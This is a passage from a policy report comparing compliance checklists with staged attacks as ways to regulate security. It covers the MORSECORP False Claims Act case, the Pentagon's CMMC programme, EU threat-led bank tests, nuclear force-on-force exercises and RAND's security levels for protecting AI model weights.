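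| July 2022 | A consultant it has hired tells it the result of an outside assessment | −142 |
| January 2023 | A whistleblower sues | |
| March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena | |
| June 2023 | MORSECORP updates its score, using an outside assessment | 57 |
| October 2023 | It updates the score again | 82 |
| May 2024 | It reports a perfect score | 110 |

MORSECORP's score of −142 meant it had lost 252 of a possible 313 points. The consultant found about 22% of the 110 controls in place, leaving roughly 86 missing or incomplete. The company then left its reported score of 104 in the database for almost 11 months. It also admitted that it had used an outside email host without checking that the host met the required standard, and that it had no complete written security plan for its systems until the month it reported the 104.

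The whistleblower, Kevin Berich, sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when someone knowingly bills it on false terms. The government alleged that MORSECORP's requests for payment were false because the company knew it had not met the security terms of its contracts. MORSECORP settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million, half of it restitution. Berich's share was $851,000, according to the Department of Justice announcement *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

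This case largely avoided the problem of Tjoflat's two experts. MORSECORP could have hired another expert to dispute its score of −142, but both experts would have had to assess the same 110 items, and neither could have argued that the contract did not require them. The government also did not have to show that anyone had stolen anything, whereas the LabMD case first failed over proof of harm. However, MORSECORP admitted the facts and settled, so no judge ruled on whether they amounted to fraud.

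Other organisations have settled similar claims. Centene, a health insurer, and its subsidiary Health Net agreed in February 2025 to pay $11,253,400 over alleged failures to meet NIST SP 800-53, the larger catalogue (Alston & Bird, *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*). They denied the allegations. Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million in October 2024. Crowell's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies the MORSECORP settlement as the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to correct its score after an outsider produced a lower one.

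These cases are rare. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's as the ninth settlement since the Justice Department announced a campaign against this kind of fraud in 2021. Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* estimates that more than 100,000 defence companies would need certification, so a contractor that inflates its score is very unlikely to be penalised unless somebody who has seen the real figures reports it. The whistleblower's share gives such people a strong reason to report it, but few of them will know both the true score and the law.

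### Checking the scores before anyone sues

The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to find false scores without waiting for whistleblowers. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established it, gives its purpose as verifying that contractors have put the required measures in place. It has three levels:

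- Level 1 covers basic safeguards for ordinary contract information, and the contractor assesses itself.
- Level 2 covers the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an approved private assessor.
- Level 3 adds requirements from a stricter NIST list, and government staff do the assessment.

At every level, a company official must affirm at least once a year that the company still complies, according to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*. That gives prosecutors a dated statement to compare with the facts.

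The first phase of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment (Styles, 2025, *DoD Begins Phased Implementation Of CMMC Final Rule*). Outside assessments for Level 2 were due to become a general requirement a year later, but the Pentagon suspended them in July 2026. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that officials told contracting staff to remove the Level 2 outside assessments and the Level 3 government assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts.

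*War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), published by the Pentagon under its new name, the Department of War, gives two main reasons for the changes. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that the cost was driving small companies away from defence work and that there were too few assessors to evaluate everyone by November.

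#### What certification costs

Officials who wrote the rule in 2024 estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 over three years on an outside Level 2 assessment and the yearly affirmations, or about $37,000 if it assessed itself. At $60 an hour, the average for an American penetration tester, $105,000 would cover the wages for more than 20 ten-day penetration tests, so supporters of baselines can't call this one cheap, as they can Cyber Essentials.

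These estimates exclude the cost of the controls themselves. The Department of War's *CMMC FAQs* says contractors already had to pay for those under their existing contracts. Critics include them, and SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) puts small businesses' compliance costs at more than $7 billion.

Both ways of counting are defensible, but they measure different things. A company that honestly scores 110 has to pay only for the assessor, while one that scores −142 has to rebuild much of its network. Some of the $7 billion therefore probably pays for work that contractors had told the Pentagon they had already done. But for a small manufacturer deciding whether to bid for its first defence contract, the whole cost is new.

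#### The pause

For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few government-led assessments, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). MORSECORP reported its score of 104 under much the same arrangement. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* warns contractors that the risk of enforcement remains. It does, but the Pentagon again depends heavily on whistleblowers.

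A task force had 60 days to review the programme, and Davies promised to publish its report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. The respondents were self-selected, and many would have had to pay to comply. By late October, the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

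The people who sell or run certification have an interest too, but they don't all want the same thing. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, says a private market in assessments is the opposite of bureaucracy. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard. Redspin, which assesses contractors, welcomed the pause. It wants to keep independent checks but focus them more on whether controls work and less on paperwork.

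Redspin also surveyed defence companies after the pause, and most respondents either had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably keener on certification than most, and many had presumably already spent much of the money needed for it.

### A red-team report as evidence

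If the Pentagon dropped the 110 requirements and the contract said only that a contractor must withstand a red team, a court would again face Tjoflat's two opposing experts. The contractor's expert would say the attackers had too much time or started with access no outsider would have, and the government's expert would say a real spy would have had more of both. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, only three of the 20 unaided testers reached an internal machine, so a contractor with that network could cite the other 17 as evidence that it had complied.

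A contract could set the time, starting point and goal of a simulated attack in advance. That would give the test a definite pass mark, but the result would still depend on who carried out the attack. A contractor can check on any day whether it has multi-factor login, but it cannot check in the same way whether it would withstand an attack by a team it has not yet faced. A penalty for failing would therefore raise the same question of fair notice that troubled the court in LabMD.

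A red-team report is also hard to use as evidence because it describes how to break in, and neither the company nor the government will want to file that in open court. Companies often commission sensitive security reports through their lawyers, hoping to keep them from opponents in a lawsuit. A list of controls can be public, and a contractor's score against it reveals little to an attacker.

Liability would also affect which tests companies buy. The most damaging number in the MORSECORP case came from a consultant that MORSECORP had hired. Other companies might conclude that they should correct their scores promptly, or that they should avoid hiring such consultants. If a successful attack during a test could lead to a lawsuit, a nervous company would be tempted to pick an inexperienced team, give it a few days and exclude the most fragile systems. The report would look much the same as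 one from a serious test that found no way in.

Some assessors are lenient too, as the payment card experiment showed, but a second assessor could identify exactly which items they had missed. If a second red team got in where the first had failed, the first could reply that it had a different scope or worse luck.

The law can still require simulated attacks. The FTC's complaint against LabMD listed penetration tests among the measures the company should have used. A contract can require a yearly test by an approved firm, with at least ten days on the network, and repair of every critical flaw within 30 days of the report. A court could check each of those duties against a calendar. To protect companies that look hard for their own weaknesses, the contract could also promise no penalty for any flaw the company reports and fixes on time. All of these terms are still checklist items, because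 the test only provides information about the network and the company's legal duties cover what it does before and after.

A red team's report can also help prove that a particular control was missing. If the report shows a server without a patch that the contract required, the contractor will struggle to explain why its compliance score counted that requirement as met.

### State laws that reward following a list

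Several states offer companies legal protection for adopting a recognised baseline. Ohio was the first, with its Data Protection Act of 2018. If customers sue a company after a data breach, alleging that it failed to take reasonable precautions, the company can defend itself by proving that its written security programme reasonably conformed to one of several named standards. These include SP 800-171 and the Critical Security Controls, the short list that grew out of the National Security Agency's advice. A company that relies on the payment card standard must also follow another listed standard.

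Connecticut's 2021 law is weaker. It protects a company that follows a listed standard from punitive damages, which a court adds as a punishment, but the company still has to compensate its customers. Texas passed a similar law in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and scaled the requirement to their size. A firm with fewer than 20 employees needs only basic measures such as password rules and staff training, while one with 100 or more has to follow a full standard.

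These laws address LabMD's problem by giving companies that want to know what "reasonable" means a list of documents to choose from. A company that follows one gets some certainty about its liability. None of the three states offers the same protection to a company merely because a red team failed to break in.

The certainty is limited, though. In Ohio the company has to prove that it "reasonably" conformed, and two experts could easily disagree about whether meeting 95 of 110 requirements is enough. The standards also vary widely in length and strictness, so a company can choose one that suits it. And if the listed controls do little to stop attackers, the states have lowered the cost of breaches for companies without reducing how often they happen.

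### Whether an honest score means fewer breaches

The False Claims Act cases provide very little evidence about whether the checklist improves security, because the offence is making untrue statements about controls. The law firm Foley (2025) points out that the MORSECORP settlement mentions no breach or loss of protected information. Lying about following a useless checklist would be the same offence.

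The Pentagon seems unsure how useful parts of the list are. Jenner & Block note that its July 2026 request for comments included a question about which controls in SP 800-171 meaningfully reduce risk. The Pentagon had made all 110 compulsory more than eight years earlier. SimIS's *Pentagon CIO on CMMC Reform* quotes Davies's general objection that "Compliance doesn't equal security". Davies has also criticised CMMC for checking a company at a single point in time.

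She also thinks it protects the wrong thing for many suppliers. The Pentagon needs a small manufacturer to keep producing parts during an attack, and Davies told DefenseScoop that CMMC contains nothing about making a production line resilient. A factory could score 110 and still be unable to restart its machines after a ransomware attack. That is a reason to add resilience requirements to the list, and they would be as easy to enforce as the existing ones.

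Compliance may also displace better security work. MORSECORP's consultant proposed 72 plans for closing its gaps, and 28 of them concerned documentation alone. Some documentation is useful, because it is hard to defend a network that nobody has described. But a small company that spends $105,000 on certification has that much less for monitoring its network or for a penetration test that could find a forgotten server. Cummings (2026) reports in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that universities asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts.

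Still, MORSECORP's score rose from −142 to 110 in 22 months. If the 110 is accurate, the company now has dozens of controls in place that were missing before. Many US federal agencies, which face no comparable penalty, have had ineffective security programmes year after year. The threat of a lawsuit probably helped MORSECORP improve, but it doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the company had hired its consultant ten months before the subpoena.

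The Pentagon could test whether such improvements reduce cyber incidents. It holds scores for a very large number of contractors, whose contracts also require them to report incidents. It could compare incident rates between high-scoring and low-scoring companies of similar size and type, adjusting for the possibility that better-protected companies notice more of their incidents. Congress would have good reason to want the answer before extending defence security rules to AI developers. The comparison needs scores that an outsider has checked, because a company that reports its own score as 104 may really be at −142. The pause means that far fewer contractors will have a checked score.

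## Banks and nuclear plants: a baseline for all, staged attacks for some

A regulator that wants staged attacks as well as a checklist has to decide whom to attack, who should play the attacker and what happens when an attack succeeds. European financial supervisors and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use both, but they have answered these questions differently.

### What nearly every financial firm must do

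The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), whose text is on EUR-Lex, has applied since January 2025. It covers 20 kinds of financial business, from banks and insurers to crypto companies and crowdfunding sites. It exempts a few small ones, such as pension funds with no more than 15 members, and gives the smallest firms lighter duties. Most of the others must:

- keep an inventory of their computer systems and information, including anything at remote sites
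- limit each person's access to what the job requires, and use strong authentication
- have a documented policy for patches and updates
- build their networks so that staff can cut off an infected part immediately
- make backups and periodically test whether they can restore them
- rehearse their recovery plans at least once a year
- test every system that supports a critical function at least once a year.

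The yearly tests can range from a questionnaire or a vulnerability scan to a full penetration test. DORA therefore covers much that a red team tends to miss, such as backups that nobody has tried to restore.

Much of DORA's wording is loose, though. A firm's patching policy must be "appropriate and comprehensive", but the act sets no number of days. Two experts could disagree about what those words require as easily as about the "reasonable" programme in the LabMD case. DORA leaves more of the detail to technical standards, and supervisors can ask a firm for its documents at any time, without waiting for a lawsuit. Its requirements are still less exact than the 110 for American defence contractors.

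### Who gets attacked

Only selected firms have to undergo a *threat-led penetration test*, a red-team exercise on live systems whose scenarios come from intelligence about the firm's likely attackers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the technical standard for these tests, starts with firms whose failure would hurt many others, including systemically important banks, payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, the clearing houses and depositories behind the securities markets, and the largest trading venues and insurers. A supervisor can excuse a listed firm if its importance or risk doesn't justify a test, and can add an unlisted one, such as a crypto company that has become important.

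The selected firms normally face a test every three years, though a supervisor can shorten or lengthen the interval. The European Central Bank (ECB) first published a handbook for these tests in 2018, and the technical standard follows its method closely. The current edition, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), bases the three-year interval on the resources and costs involved. The ECB designed the framework for firms that are important to the financial system and already "sufficiently mature" in their technology. It makes sense to build that maturity first, because a firm doesn't need a three-month simulated attack to discover that it has no working patching process.

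### One test, from first letter to attestation

Suppose the ECB, which supervises the euro area's most significant banks, selects one of them. The bank then goes through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The bank decides which functions to test and hires the attackers | Up to 6 months to submit the scope |
| Threat intelligence | An outside company studies who might attack the bank, and how | About 4 weeks |
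| Attack | The red team works on the live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Joint review | Attackers and defenders write reports and replay the attack together | Up to 10 weeks |
| Repair plan | The bank summarises the findings and says how it will fix them | Up to 8 weeks |

A bank that used all the time allowed and ran an attack of the minimum length would need about 60 weeks, plus the time the authority took to approve each document. It would spend more than a third of every three-year cycle on the test.

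#### Preparation

The bank appoints a small control team to run the test. Within the bank, only this team and top management know about the test, and the team refers to it by a code name. The staff who defend the network have to believe that any attack they notice is real. A test manager from the authority and at least one deputy follow the test throughout.

The control team lists every function whose failure would do the bank serious harm, and gives written reasons for leaving any of them out of the test. For the rest, it sets *flags*, the goals that the attackers will try to reach, such as altering a payment file without anyone noticing. The bank's board approves this document, and then the authority does. A bank that wants to leave out its most fragile systems therefore has to justify the exclusion to an authority that can refuse it.

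The technical standard also limits whom the bank can hire. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more members with at least two years each. The firm that supplies the team must provide five references and carry insurance against negligence. If the authority thinks the team doesn't qualify, the bank can't sign the contract. The most significant banks must always use outside testers. Other firms can use their own staff if the authority agrees, but must use outside testers for every third test.

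#### Intelligence and attack

The intelligence company searches for whatever a real attacker could find, including leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, revealing posts by employees and information for sale on criminal markets. It then describes the likely attackers and proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of the bank's services, the accuracy of its data and the confidentiality of its information. One scenario can cover a kind of attack that nobody has tried yet.

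During the attack, the red team reports to the control team and the test managers every week. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as a password or a connection to the internal network, to reach the next stage. If a defender notices the intrusion, the control team tries to stop the alarm from spreading and proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the attackers and defenders can continue the test together openly.

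Testing live systems is risky because a mistake could crash something customers depend on. The bank can suspend the test, and the attackers must be able to switch off their tools remotely and remove them afterwards.

DORA also extends the tests to suppliers. A firm's contracts must require the technology companies that support its critical functions to take part. Firms that depend on the same supplier can run a pooled test of it. Few other official tools examine connections like those that CISA's red team followed out of the US agency.

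#### Review, repair and recognition

After the attack, the red team has four weeks to report what it did. The defenders then learn that the intruders were hired, and write their own report on which steps they detected. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the two sides review it together and try variations they had no time for earlier. The federal agency's staff improved most during a collaborative phase like this, and European firms get one in every test.

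The bank then sends the authority a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must give the underlying cause, the proposed fix, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of leaving the finding unfixed.

Finally, the authority issues an *attestation*, a certificate that the bank carried out the test properly. A bank that operates in several EU countries can show the attestation to their authorities instead of repeating the test in each country. Those authorities can also observe the test or assign a manager to it.

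### Why nobody passes or fails

The attestation lists the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack, whether the bank used its own staff and which documents the authority examined. It does not record whether the attackers got in. A bank can receive one even if it lost every flag, and can be refused one because its defenders had heard about the test, even if they kept every intruder out. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which applies to the most significant banks, allows the ECB to withhold an attestation or order a repeat if a bank breaks the rules of the test.

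The framework states that a test will not produce a "pass or fail". The ECB describes the tests as learning exercises and "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". A pass mark would also be hard to interpret, because attackers who receive a password from the bank will probably reach more flags than those who don't, and each bank faces scenarios written for it alone. Two banks that each lost two flags out of five may have very different defences. A penalty for losing flags would also give the control team a reason to choose easy scenarios and delay the leg-ups.

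Few people see the results. The full reports go to the bank's control team, its defenders and the test managers. The authority receives the summary and the repair plan, and can ask for versions of the full reports without machine names and other sensitive details. For the most significant banks, the bank's supervisory team assesses the summary and plan and follows up on them as part of its ordinary work. Other authorities involved may also see them, but customers and investors do not.

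A bank can get into trouble for not fixing the weaknesses a staged attack reveals, but the attack itself is not graded pass or fail. The law requires the bank to hold the test, meet the deadlines and produce a repair plan, and a supervisor can check each of these from documents.

### What these tests find

British regulators have a similar programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers most often imitated foreign governments, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They usually came in through a supplier, a deceived employee or an insider.

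The testers mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses. They found unpatched and badly configured systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and shared folders, accounts with too much access, and networks with too few internal barriers. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Monitoring software was often poorly tuned and missed the early stages of an attack. The Bank of England calls some of these gaps "foundational".

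The list closely resembles the one from the US federal agency, and both sides of the dispute can cite it. Critics of checklists can point out that these companies are among the most closely supervised in Britain, yet it still took hired attackers to expose passwords in a spreadsheet. Defenders of checklists can answer that standard lists of controls already cover nearly every weakness. The Bank of England matches each finding to an entry in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and the publication suggests that firms consider Cyber Essentials.

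The critics are right on one point. If sophisticated firms with large security teams have these items on their lists and still don't do them everywhere, somebody has to check how the controls work in practice. A red team could do this, but for passwords in shared folders, so could an automated search, which would cover every folder.

The summary is much less useful for measuring whether British finance is getting safer. It counts 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per test, but leaves out how many attempts failed, how many firms had each weakness and how often the attackers reached their goal. The firms taking part also change from year to year. A bank's board can learn from the findings, but nobody can use them to compare this year's 13 firms with last year's.

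#### Standard rules, different attackers

Requiring minimum experience, a minimum length and at least three scenarios should make these tests more consistent than the ones at the American university. Leg-ups also help, because the European rules allow the control team to let testers into a network they have failed to enter. Most of the unaided testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues never got into the inner network, so they learned nothing about it.

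But British regulators evidently still expect different teams to find different things. The Bank of England urges firms to change testing companies between tests, partly because a new one brings new methods, and says regulators will look more closely at firms that don't. Changing companies helps find more weaknesses, but it makes two reports on the same bank harder to compare.

### What a large test costs

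Neither the EU nor the Bank of England publishes a price per test. SureCloud, a software vendor with an interest in the market, says a threat-led test costs £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests.

The higher figure is plausible. At $60 an hour each, the minimum team of three would earn about £65,000 for 12 full-time weeks. The bank also has to pay for the intelligence company, for preparation and reports, and for the testing firm's overheads and profit. The £200,000 probably leaves out the cost of repairs and of the bank's own staff, who may work on the test for more than a year.

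For the £200,000 price of one test, a government could buy about 450 basic Cyber Essentials certificates for small firms. A bank whose failure could disrupt a country's payments warrants more protection than a small accountancy practice, and a test every three years costs about £67,000 a year, which is very little to such a bank. The price matters if a regulator wants to extend the tests to all firms. Testing 1,000 firms on a three-year cycle would cost about £67 million a year, and at CBEST's rate of 13 tests a year, reaching them all would take 77 years. In 2024 British regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, for a wider range of firms.

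### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

In the NRC's physical security tests, people with laser guns try to fight their way into a nuclear power plant and simulate destroying the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. The programme may change soon, or may have changed already, because an executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to revise many of its rules, including those on reactor security, to reduce burdens and focus on credible risks. The account below describes the long-standing arrangement.

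Each plant must meet a detailed baseline covering fences, alarms, searches, background checks, weapons and training. The rules require at least ten armed responders, for example. NRC inspectors check these items in routine inspections and check the plant's computer security separately. The plants also hold their own drills and exercises.

The rules also require a result, which is that a plant's guards can defeat the *design basis threat*, the attacker officially defined for protected sites. The public definition describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may strike from several directions at once and may have help from an insider. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. The threat has an upper limit, because the NRC doesn't expect private guards to fight off a foreign army.

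The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to test this with *force-on-force* exercises at least once every three years. The attackers try to reach everything in a "target set", a group of equipment whose combined loss could damage the reactor's core. The defence succeeds if the guards stop them before they reach all of it.

#### A standing attack force

The NRC's earlier exercises were much less uniform. GAO reported in 2003 that many plants had put on extra guards for the exercises. It also reported that the mock attackers had often lacked training in terrorist tactics and used rubber guns, so a plant could do well because its opponents were weak.

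The next year, the nuclear industry set up a permanent, trained group of mock attackers to travel from plant to plant. The design basis threat fixes how strong the attackers are, and the group provides attackers with similar training each time. If one plant stops them and another doesn't, the reason is more likely to be a difference between the plants. Bank tests don't allow this comparison because each has its own scenarios and usually its own attackers.

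Luck still matters, because a plant's guards who would lose one attack in five would win two exercises in a row 64% of the time.

The standing force also created a conflict of interest. The industry hired Wackenhut to run it, a security company that also supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so the company's employees could be staging attacks against their own colleagues. The 2005 law required the NRC to limit such conflicts. European rules address a similar problem by requiring the red team to be independent of anyone who defends the bank.

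### The two designs compared

| | Financial firms in the EU | Nuclear power plants in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the baseline | Nearly all firms | All plants |
| Who gets attacked | Selected firms | All operating plants |
| How often | Normally every three years | At least every three years |
| Who describes the attacker | An intelligence company, separately for each firm | The NRC, once for all plants |
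| Who plays the attacker | A team that the firm hires, or sometimes its own staff | A standing force that the industry provides |
| Do the defenders know? | No | Yes |
| What a successful attack leads to | A repair plan, which supervisors follow up | Correction of the defects, which the NRC must ensure |

The NRC can judge whether a plant's defence worked because it specifies in advance how strong an attacker the plant must stop. DORA sets no such threshold, so if testers capture a flag at a bank, the result shows that the bank has a weakness but not that it has fallen below a required standard.

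A regulator could write a design basis threat for hackers, but it would be harder to make precise. If a rule limits the number of attackers and the weight of their explosives, the regulator can estimate much of what they could do to a building. It is much harder to estimate what three hackers could do in 12 weeks, because one unknown software flaw could help them more than an extra year of work would.

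The companies that must meet the threat description will also want a say in what it includes. GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had dropped some weapons from its staff's draft after the industry objected to the cost of defending against them. GAO thought this made it look as if the NRC had based the threat on what plants could afford to stop. Lawmakers who borrow the idea, as some have in bills on AI, would face the same pressure from the companies they regulate.

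#### How artificial the tests are

Unlike real attacks, exercises at nuclear plants are usually announced weeks ahead, because the plant needs a second set of guards to protect the site while the first set takes part. Guards who expect an attack that week will be more alert than on an ordinary night. The exercises also use no real bullets or explosives, so referees have to decide what would have happened.

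The banks avoid the problem of notice by not telling their defenders about the test, but their attackers are restricted in other ways. They can't bribe or threaten an employee or deliberately interrupt a critical service. They can show that they gained the access needed to stop the bank's payments, but not how well the bank would cope if payments stopped. Because the control team stops alarms from spreading, the test may also end before senior managers have had to handle a crisis.

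Leg-ups compensate for some of this. The ECB reasons that an advanced attacker with more time and no legal or moral limits could have obtained the same information. That is reasonable for a password, which a criminal might buy, but it assumes the attacker would have got past the defence in question. Once the control team has let the attackers in, a bank gets little credit for an excellent outer defence.

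Most of these limits favour the defenders, so they cast much more doubt on a good result than on a bad one. In the 1990s, mock attackers exposed serious weaknesses at nearly half of the nuclear plants they tested, although the plants had months of notice and the attackers were often poorly trained. The artificial conditions can hardly explain those failures. When a plant's guards repel an attack they were expecting, the test shows only that they can do so when prepared.

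## Securing model weights: RAND's levels and the EU code

The NRC describes an attacker, then asks what a nuclear plant needs to stop it. RAND, an American research organisation, took much the same approach to AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report describes five categories of attacker and lists what a developer would probably need to stop each from stealing its model weights. No law requires anyone to follow the lists, but several later standards and proposals use RAND's levels.

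### Five attackers, five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It collected 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking a password to an armed break-in, and looked for real cases of each. The experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker targeting an average technology company.

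A *security level* (SL) is the protection needed to stop one category. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | One measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login for sensitive accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | No more than 20 people can copy the weights |
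| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

RAND assigned each security measure to a level by identifying the weakest attackers who could plausibly use the attack method it blocks. For example, if a method scored 1 for everyone up to criminal syndicates but 2 for state hackers, RAND put the defence against it in SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case one defence fails.

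The scheme is therefore a hybrid. An assessor could check most of the measures one by one, but they are adequate only if they stop the attacker who defines the level. A developer could have every measure listed for SL3 and still lose its weights to a criminal gang, which would mean its protection fell short of SL3.

RAND describes its lists as estimated minimum requirements and says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It intends them to inform a security team's judgement, not replace it, and warns that a prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its own needs. A law that simply copied the SL3 list would go against this advice.

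Attackers may also have become more capable since 2024. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable. AISI has already observed a model completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. If AI lets a criminal gang use a method that once required a state's resources, the defence against that method belongs in SL3, but a developer following the 2024 list would not know that.

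#### SL2 and SL4 compared

| | SL2 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Within 7 days on personal devices and 21 on production systems | Critical updates within 2 and 7 days |
| Where the weights are | On servers, encrypted | In a physically separate setup, with few connections to anything else |
| Who can get near them | Authorised people; visitors sign in | No one person, or pair of people, without further approval; no phones or laptops |
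| Security staff | A qualified team on call at all hours | About 100 people, at least ten with direct experience of state-level hackers |
| Independent layers of defence | None specified | Four |
| Outside testers | An accredited firm | A team with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services |

SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice and resembles the baselines that banks and defence contractors already have. SL4 would change how a company works, because researchers could no longer use many of their usual tools on the weights. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

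The higher levels also include the measures in existing checklists, though RAND doesn't require certification. SL3 includes the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, which American defence contractors must meet, and SL4 includes controls equivalent to those in a strict federal standard for cloud services.

#### What the red teams are for

At SL1, the developer's own staff look for flaws once a year. From SL2 upwards, outsiders have to test the system before it is considered secure. At SL3, RAND asks for an elite, well-funded external team that can read the system's design and code and use an employee's login. It can also have almost any other access it requests, if that lets it test another part of the system.

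RAND also sets something close to a pass mark for these tests, which European bank tests lack. SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of either as a failure of the whole system's security. At SL4, testers start beside the weights and try to smuggle them out, while a program planted inside repeatedly tries to connect to the internet.

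RAND's limits on copying show why a list of security controls needs adversarial testing. One option at SL3 lets approved researchers run any code on the weights but restricts how much data comes out. RAND suggests a total limit of less than 1% of the weights' size per year and a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a 1-terabyte model, 1% is 10 gigabytes a year, but 50 full quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take a complete copy in 20 months without exceeding any account's quota.

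RAND warns that a thief may not need a complete copy, since a compressed version or one part of the model might work nearly as well. It advises developers to assume the useful portion is no more than a tenth of the full size. On that assumption, the 50 accounts would need only two months. An assessor could confirm that the developer had set a 1-gigabyte quota without asking whether it was too generous, but a thief would work that out quickly.

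### The American lists still in draft

Three efforts since 2024 could bring parts of RAND's scheme closer to a compliance baseline, but none has yet produced a finished list that a frontier developer must follow.

The most detailed of these is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft's threat model is an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

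Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an *overlay*, a set of additions and changes to NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building and running only code that the developer has tested and signed. The surrounding network would not be connected to the internet. The physical connections out of an enclave would carry too little data for anyone to steal the weights through them, even if every other defence failed. This version covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so a developer could meet all of it and still be far from SL5. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also promises a roadmap.

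NIST is writing its own overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI, in January 2026, and took comments on the outline until mid-February (NIST, 2026). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST listed no full draft of any overlay then. Controls for AI developers, one of five proposed subjects, would be the most relevant to weight theft, but NIST didn't outline them first. It plans to link them to its existing guidance on secure software and on preventing misuse of powerful models.

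Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 is the only one of the three with legal force. Congress enacted it in December 2025, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text. The Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it buys, including the model weights, and then require its AI contractors to follow it. The framework should draw on NIST's publications and extend CMMC, the certification programme for defence contractors. Its strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon also has to weigh the framework's benefits against how much it could slow AI development. The section does not mention red teams or penetration tests, so any requirement to combine compliance with adversarial testing would have to come from the framework.

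Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only one for a progress update, due by 16 June 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* notes that the date has passed but does not say whether Congress received the update. The Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments a month after that date, so the framework is supposed to extend a programme that is under review.

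These lists also cover only part of what a thief might want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the five-level method to techniques for improving models and finds 44 ways to steal them. A developer can lock its weights in one place, but an employee can give away a technique in a short conversation. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so, like the first one, it is not ready to use as law.

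### The EU code

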